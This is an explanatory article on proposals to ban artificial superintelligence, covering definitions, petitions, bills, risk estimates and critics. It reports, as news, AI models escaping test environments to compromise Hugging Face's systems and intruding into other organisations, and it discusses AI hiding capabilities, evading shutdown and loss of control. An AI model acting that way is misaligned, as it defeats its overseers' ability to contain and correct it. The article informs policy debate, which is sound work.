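# Should artificial superintelligence be banned worldwide? The arguments, and the comparison with the tobacco industry

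## What is superintelligence, and who wants to ban it?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. Since 2025, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to ban its development, worldwide if possible. Opponents answer that no law could define or enforce such a ban, that it would deprive the world of large benefits, or that ordinary regulation would do more good. Another question is whether AI companies have behaved like the tobacco firms that hid the dangers of their product.

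### The basic terms

A much-quoted definition of superintelligence comes from the preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition of October 2025, which describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition requires breadth as well as skill. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligent system would outdo the best mathematicians at proofs, the best negotiators at bargaining and the best hackers at breaking into networks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead, a small difference that would matter a good deal in a statute.

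The word also has a looser use. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump decided that AI had a branding problem and renamed the whole technology "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. An American official who says "super intelligence" may therefore mean AI in general, including ordinary chatbots.

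Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. A single system that could do the work of a competent architect, bookkeeper and programmer could reasonably be called AGI. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability across those tasks, and some researchers expect AI to advance quickly from AGI to superintelligence once it can do AI research.

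Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which is so large that people write it as a power of ten. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress covers "advanced" systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A machine performing a trillion operations per second would need more than 300,000 years to do that many. AI companies do it much faster by running many thousands of specialised chips at once.

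Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model might design and test its own successor, which would then do the same job better and faster, with people contributing less at each round. AI could then progress faster than anyone can check it. The Future of Life Institute considers this urgent enough for a separate demand. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), by the institute's policy director, responds to a joint statement by heads of state and calls for immediate limits on the practice.

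Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped the closed environments where it was testing their hacking skills and had compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). OpenAI could still stop the models, so this was a small, reversible incident and well short of a full loss of control. The same article describes intrusions by Anthropic's models into three organisations, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with its testing partner that left the models connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute described the most extreme case in a December 2025 report as "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", a phrase Lord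 Hunt quoted in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to support his call for a moratorium.

### How close the technology has come

In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real computer-based projects from professions such as architecture, product design and video game development. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, and the best one at the time could fully automate 2.5% of the projects. That score predates every model released in 2026, so it is now only a baseline.

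Fourteen months later, in December 2026, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported that the leading models solve complex, multistep problems expertly and on their own, and write internal code, one ingredient of recursive self-improvement. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while working with the company's model Claude. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered it, so it is better evidence of what insiders now think possible than of what AI has done.

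The companies are open about pursuing superintelligence. Meta has a division named Superintelligence Labs, whose head, Alexandr Wang, wrote that same month that "superintelligence is arriving". He added that the industry should stop treating it as inevitable and would probably have to leave its "default path" for people to keep control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that the firms were pursuing a "$10 trillion mission to create superintelligence".

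### From a pause letter to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, made the first widely noticed demand in March 2023. Its open letter, which Elon Musk signed, asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed the call.

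Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It does not call for a pause, a law or any other specific measure, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed it too, after refusing to sign the pause letter. He thinks the letter did lasting damage because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if all such people wanted everything stopped immediately.

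The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), this time with a statement that targeted superintelligence and left existing AI alone. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions were met: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support would be enough. Several signatories defend this vagueness, saying that the purpose was to make a widely held opinion visible before anyone drafted a policy.

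The signatories drew as much attention as the wording. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, as well as Russell, five Nobel laureates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed despite their opposing politics. Other signatories included the retired US Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

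More than 800 people had signed at the release, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 by that evening. On 26 July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The number of signatures on an open petition measures its reach but cannot show what share of AI researchers, or of the public in any country, agrees.

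The institute cited a US poll published the same day. The relevant result for a ban is that 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the 5% that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", as Hardin quotes him. That goes beyond the result, because a person can dislike unregulated development, or have no opinion about it, without opposing the race.

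### ControlAI's campaign among legislators

While the institute gathered signatures from the public, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, approached individual lawmakers. Its staff had no contacts among British parliamentarians when they began writing to them in December 2024. They briefed those who agreed to meet on the risk of human extinction, then asked them to add their names publicly to the campaign. ControlAI (2026) reported more than 110 UK supporters by January 2026. An assessment by lgonza and a co-author counted 125 by 5 May, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. It estimated that about half of the politicians who had not backed the campaign before their meeting went on to do so. Both writers belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they took their figures largely from ControlAI, a conflict of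 interest that they declare. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*, an outside report, put the total above 100 in December 2025, which is consistent with ControlAI's figures.

In the campaign statement, those 125 people describe superintelligent systems as a threat to national and global security and ask the government for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not mention a prohibition, so a parliamentarian who opposes a ban could sign it in good conscience. ControlAI itself wants a ban, through national laws and then international agreements modelled on those against nuclear proliferation.

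Support for the ban itself came later and from fewer people. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons set the bill's second reading for 13 November. Backbench bills seldom become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* called this one unlikely to go much further without ministers' support.

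The campaign has had other effects at Westminster. It led to two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Including those abroad, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices, and it says its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. By 1 June it put the number of lawmakers at over 300, across the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. These figures count briefings, which do not commit lawmakers to anything.

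### Ban, pause and pacing

People use the words "ban", "pause" and "moratorium" loosely. Bloomberg described the October 2025 statement as a call for a ban, The Nation Thailand as a call for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety as a call for a moratorium. Russell, who signed it, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. There are four separate demands, which differ in what they would forbid and how the restrictions would end.

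| Demand | What it forbids | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ban | Developing superintelligence | When the stated conditions hold |
| Permanent ban | Developing superintelligence | Only if legislators pass a new law |
| Pause | Some current AI development, such as training above a set level | After a fixed period, or once rules or safeguards exist |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; developers deliberately go more slowly | No set end; superintelligence remains permissible |

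The October 2025 statement is a conditional ban. It would end once its conditions were met, whereas a permanent ban would stay until a legislature repealed it. If scientists never reached a consensus, the conditional ban would last as long as a permanent one. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, criticised the statement's "until proven safe" clause because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence for ever.

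A pause takes effect immediately and applies to models that companies are training now, as the one proposed in the March 2023 letter would have. Without a pause, a ban on superintelligence would not affect those models until someone came close to building superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill combines what Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described as a permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI.

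Pacing entered the debate in September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI spoke in favour of it. Within days, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, rejected the idea in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that reaching superintelligence later would do nothing to reduce the danger of reaching it. His own proposal includes no condition for ending the ban. The Future of Life Institute's executive director, Aguirre (2026), welcomed the calls for pacing in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but wanted practical measures to match the urgency.

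### The main camps

Supporters of a ban, among them Miotti and the former British defence secretary Browne (2026), want states to agree that nobody may build superintelligence, either permanently or until it is shown to be safe. Supporters of pacing or licensing want development to continue more slowly or under outside supervision. The two groups overlap. Hinton and Bengio signed the October 2025 statement, and a year later they joined 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards (The News International, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*). Those who want to build quickly include the Trump administration, which sees itself in a race with China and has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. Doubters such as the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, think that superintelligence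 is not coming and that the danger lies with the people who control existing AI.

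## How could a law define what is forbidden?

A law that can send people to prison for building superintelligence has to make clear what they may not build, and critics of a ban doubt that anyone can draft such a law. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the British government, spoke of "considerable debate and uncertainty" around both AGI and superintelligence, but added that the possibility of either deserved serious attention (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Legislators have drafted definitions anyway, but these differ so much that the same AI system could be illegal under one and lawful under another.

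### The definitions side by side

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets the highest threshold for what to forbid. A ban using its definition would still allow a system that outperformed most people at most tasks.

Three weeks before the statement appeared, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had set a lower threshold for superintelligence in S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A system qualifies if it meets three conditions, or could easily be modified to meet them all: it can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and it could alter its own functions in ways that escape human control. S. 2938 would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme,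 with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing, but it would not ban superintelligence. The programme would draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, and by the time Sanders introduced it on 23 September, the definition had changed. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes "an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also count AI that is capable of disempowering humanity as superintelligence, regardless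 of how well it performs other tasks.

In Britain, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Alex Sobel's bill, defines superintelligence by the damage it could do, not by comparison with human minds. It covers AI that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise overcome the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, helped ControlAI write the draft, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page. The emergency shutdown amendment of March 2026 took a similar approach. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes its definition as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

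The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed its own ban in November 2026. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, the ordinance covers technology that can improve itself autonomously and is capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence.

| Text | What the AI must be able to do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
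| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None; it is a petition |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | Match or exceed humans across most domains or tasks, act autonomously, and potentially alter itself beyond human control | Testing and study |
| Sanders–Casar summary (3 September 2026) | Match or exceed humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
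| Sanders–Casar bill (23 September 2026) | Exceed humans across most domains, or destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| ControlAI's UK draft (2026) | Seriously damage national security by overcoming state authorities | Permanent ban |
| Bloomington ordinance (November 2026) | Vastly outperform any human and improve itself | Local ban |

The words "match or exceed" matter a great deal, because a permanent ban on AI that can match people is also a permanent ban on AGI. A voter could fear superintelligence, want AGI, and support the September summary without noticing that it forbade both. The same words have less effect in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because its definition has two further conditions and meeting it does not make anything illegal.

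Sanders and Casar switched to "exceeds", which excludes a system that only equals people, but they did not specify which people it must exceed. If the comparison is with an average adult, a system could qualify by being slightly better than average in a little over half of all domains, and there is no agreed list of domains. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, the threshold is nearly as high as the Statement's. The Statement avoids this problem by specifying "all humans", and its use of "significantly" excludes systems that are only slightly better.

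### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The Senate version is S. 5493, and the House version, which Casar introduced a day later, is H.R. 10538. The legislation would bar anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding superintelligence, according to a Hong Kong news report on the draft, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. The same ban would apply to any system with dangerous "precursor" traits, which include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and recursive self-improvement. On a press call, Casar singled out recursive self-improvement as critical, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

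The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, meaning systems at or above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established safety rules. Until then, The Standard reports, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but read literally, the pause would stop a company from retraining one to fix a security flaw. The pause would have no fixed length. A president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty or end it quickly with lenient rules.

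The department would have cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers. Its staff would monitor the most capable systems from development on, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Once the pause ended, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

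Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who made no decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. According to HK01, the government could also seize the company's assets.

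The bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Congress cannot impose a ban on other countries, but the bill would commit American officials to seeking a worldwide one.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Neither version has become law, and the Senate's is with the commerce committee and the House's with the oversight committee. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda on "day 1". The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have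 to introduce them again. They would also have to get the legislation past President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

### Capability, compute and precursors

All these texts use one or more of three criteria to define what is forbidden: what a system can do, how much computation was used to train it, and which activities and abilities usually come before superintelligence.

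A capability test targets the danger directly. Its main weakness is timing, since nobody can measure what a system does until someone has built it, and by then the developer has already broken the law. The measurements may also be misleading. S. 2938 lists an AI system "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" as a form of scheming, and a system that did this successfully would pass a capability test it ought to fail. A test of general ability also misses narrow dangers. An AI that excelled at designing deadly viruses but at little else would not exceed humans across most domains, though the second route in the Sanders–Casar definition could cover it. ControlAI's harm-based definition covers more of these narrow dangers but may be too broad, because an adaptive hacking program that disabled police networks might satisfy it without being generally intelligent.

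Training compute is much easier to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training begins. Both American bills use a compute threshold to decide which "advanced" systems come under the pause or the testing programme, but not to define superintelligence. Such a threshold can cover harmless systems, such as a huge model that only predicts the weather, and miss dangerous ones trained with less compute, which become easier to build as training methods improve. The threshold would therefore need updating. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new secretary could adjust the figure every year. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could only propose a new definition, which would take effect after Congress approved it. This slower process keeps an important decision with elected legislators, but they may take years over it.

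ControlAI's draft relies most on precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants. Resources are measurable inputs, above all computing power, and the government could require major suppliers to keep a register of their customers. Skills are abilities that suggest superintelligence is near: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology, all without meaningful human direction. Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence easier to build. The draft names only automated AI research, but ministers could add others.

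Work designed to materially improve one of those skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Good intentions would be no defence, so a firm that built an autonomous hacking tool to help banks find holes in their own networks could face the same charge as one that set out to build superintelligence.

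The ban on automated AI research has the opposite fault. Under the draft, AI does research with "material autonomy" only if no person has specified or approved its aims and methods before each important stage. An employee who approved every proposal without reading it would keep the company within the law, even if the AI had devised all the aims and methods. ControlAI closed this loophole for the precursor skills by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on automated research contains nothing similar.

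Sanders has also tried to restrict a much earlier stage of AI development. In March 2026 he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Officials can identify a data centre under construction more easily than a superintelligence. But a data centre may serve hospitals as well as AI developers, and the freeze would not limit what companies train in the data centres they already have.

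### How the tests apply to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, first released in September 2026, shows how much these tests differ. It does not meet the Statement's definition, because there is no good evidence that it significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomington's test, "vastly outperforming any human", would exclude it for the same reason.

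The answer is less clear under the first Sanders–Casar wording. Astra would have been illegal if it could match human performance across a "broad range" of tasks, but the summary does not specify how broad. Under the later wording, the answer depends on whether a court compares Astra with ordinary adults or with experts. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition would add an argument about whether Astra could alter its own functions enough to escape control.

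The precursor tests are more likely to catch it. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, MeriTalk describes one by a Meta model. The Sanders–Casar bill includes unauthorised cyberattacks among the traits it would forbid, and ControlAI's draft includes independent hacking as a precursor skill. The American bill could therefore prohibit a newer model with the same ability even if it were not superintelligent, at least until its developer removed the ability. This part of the bill could apply to products that companies already sell, although Sanders and Casar present the bill as a ban on a future technology.

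The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Meta gave a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024. Both exceed the lower threshold and fall well below the higher one. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, which exceeds both thresholds. Astra probably exceeds both too, though that is an inference from its date and standing. The lower threshold would pause work on any new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, even if it could do no more than a chatbot from 2023.

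### Vague terms in other laws

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, objected that the Bloomington ordinance was too vague, calling it "well intentioned, but likely to accomplish virtually nothing". He compared it with an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong", and asked, "How will we know?" In his view, terms such as AGI and superintelligence are so malleable that a blanket ban only causes confusion, and by some definitions the technology already exists. He would prefer the city to regulate what it can control, such as road cameras and its own purchases of digital technology.

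Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, concedes that the city cannot currently enforce it, because experts disagree about where the threshold lies and when AI will reach it. The council had already removed possible fines for users and a rule requiring 95% of eligible voters to approve any repeal. Rollo says enforcement was never the purpose. He argues that fines of $2,500 a day would mean nothing to OpenAI, but that hundreds of cities with similar laws would force state and federal legislators to take the subject seriously, and that residents might gain grounds to seek court injunctions against AI companies. This is a reasonable defence of the ordinance as a protest, but it does not answer Cate's question.

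Drug law offers a better answer than Rollo's. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs by loose criteria such as a "high potential for abuse", and officials then decide which substances meet them. Prosecutors can therefore show that a drug is on the list instead of having to convince a jury that it is too strong. American competition law is even less precise. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and judges have been working out what that means ever since. So a statute can use imprecise words if someone makes them specific before people go to prison. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and defendants facing a 20-year sentence would have a strong reason to ask them to.

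By this standard Bloomington's ordinance is weak, because the city has no expert body to specify its terms. The Sanders–Casar bill is stronger on the pause, which would give the department a number to apply, than on the ban, which still needs a test for "exceeds human cognitive performance". ControlAI's draft delegates the most detail, requiring ministers to prescribe precautions for developers, publish the evidence behind them and review that assessment at least every six months. But unlike officials who list a drug, regulators could not examine a superintelligence before banning it. They would have to list warning signs instead, and could not be sure they had chosen the right ones.

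## Why do supporters want a ban?

People who support a ban despite these drafting problems think that the alternative could be human extinction. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows how to control it.
3. A failure of control could be irreversible and affect everyone.
4. Competition stops any one company from halting alone.
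5. Therefore states must prohibit it.

The case for a ban depends mainly on the second and third premises. If developers could reliably control superintelligence, or could always recover from a failure, a ban would be hard to justify on safety grounds. The first premise mainly affects how urgent a ban is, since legislators would have time to learn more before acting if the danger were fifty years away. The fourth is the reason for requiring a law instead of relying on companies' promises.

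The conclusion also depends on two unlisted assumptions: that states could enforce a ban well enough to reduce the danger, and that the reduction would be worth giving up the benefits of superintelligence. The second premise describes current knowledge, so it supports a ban only until someone works out how to control superintelligence. Anyone who wants a permanent ban also has to argue that nobody ever will, or that people should not build superintelligence even if they could control it.

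### How likely disaster would have to be

The argument for a ban can hold even if disaster is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence in the next twenty years, a 40% chance that its developers then fail to control it, and a 50% chance that this failure kills everyone. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a ban that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives on average, leaving aside the ban's drawbacks. A sceptic who puts each step at 10% gets a one in a thousand chance of extinction, and at that level the benefits of the technology might outweigh the risk.

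Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. Few people would board after that warning, but nobody could opt out of the effects of superintelligence.

Axios also collected the first four estimates in the table below. The last two come from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, as Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

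| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | By September 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction from AI |
| Elon Musk | By September 2026 | Up to 20% | Human extinction from AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| AI experts (median) | 2022 | 3% | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
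| Expert forecasters (median) | 2022 | 0.38% | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Amodei's includes outcomes short of extinction. Hubinger's covers ten years, while the tournament's forecasts covered nearly eighty. The tournament also took place before OpenAI released GPT-4.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of the numbers has a scientific basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash because many similar drivers have crashed before. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. There are no past events comparable to superintelligence and no theory that predicts its behaviour, so forecasters can only guess. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament put the risk at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. They had months to persuade each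 other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

A good track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take about a hundred million predictions for a common scoring rule to reveal the flaw in a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

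This is a good reason not to treat Hubinger's 10% as a measurement, but a risk that nobody can calculate could still be high. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne bases part of his argument on this uncertainty. He recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and Browne thinks nobody should build it without one.

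Narayanan and Kapoor start from the same lack of knowledge but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". The dispute is therefore about who has to prove their case. Supporters of a ban want superintelligence to be treated like a medicine, which a company must show is safe before selling it. Software companies generally don't have to provide such proof.

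### Whether anyone can build it

The strongest version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. The podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) goes through the reasoning step by step.

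Soares does not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive. In September 2025 he thought it could arrive that year or take ten years, but probably not twenty. He points out that a chimpanzee's brain is very similar to a human's, yet only humans built a civilisation. Someone observing early primates, he says, could not have told when one species was about to cross that threshold, and AI may have similar thresholds.

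In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. AI companies expect their models to work out the missing steps by improving themselves. Newport calls this an idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

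In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) found no evidence of such self-improvement. When researchers tried to get models to improve themselves, the gains levelled off after one or two rounds. People had devised every major advance in design. Research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the annual gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025. The exam result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that already scores close to 100% has little left to gain. The review ends in November 2025, so it does not cover the internal code that leading models were writing a year later, though writing that code is not sustained self-improvement either.

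In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", because intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale from mouse to human to machine. They argue that power is what matters, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained power by using tools. They therefore think an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

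This criticism undermines less of the first premise than it might seem to. A system could be dangerous even if it can't be placed on any scale of intelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They disagree with supporters of a ban mainly about whether people can stay in control of it. Newport's doubts are more fundamental, but he too wants governments to intervene, because he thinks the pursuit of superintelligence makes companies reckless even if they never achieve it.

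### Whether anyone can control it

Soares contrasts modern AI with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers knew what every line of Deep Blue's code did. Today's developers understand the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, but not the resulting model. Soares compares this to breeding animals without knowing anything about DNA. A breeder gets roughly the animal they wanted, along with traits nobody chose, and he expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to have goals nobody chose either.

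Hinton and Bengio think the danger is substantial but don't claim that disaster is nearly certain. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, Bengio hopes for a safe route to superintelligence. Hardin quotes him as saying that researchers must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether the harm comes from the system's own goals or from its users. His position supports a conditional ban, but Yudkowsky and Soares would need to be persuaded that the condition could ever be met.

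Some of the warnings come from researchers at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, meaning getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, publicly agreed and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A third researcher, Samuel Marks, said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) published all three statements, but also warned readers that they were "impossible to validate or appraise".

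Hubinger's claim about whether Anthropic has a plan is much better evidence than his figure for extinction. He is well placed to know this because producing a plan is his team's job. The extinction figure is his personal guess about something that has never happened. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he also qualified his warning, saying that "the risk from present models is low".

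Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem more powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger wrote. This explanation fits Coxon poorly. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI.

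The fame of Coxon's warning does not make it more credible. More than 100 million people viewed his post within days, while a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the difference partly to public anger over data centres and partly to what economists call an availability cascade. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, which can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one.

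### The 2026 incidents as evidence

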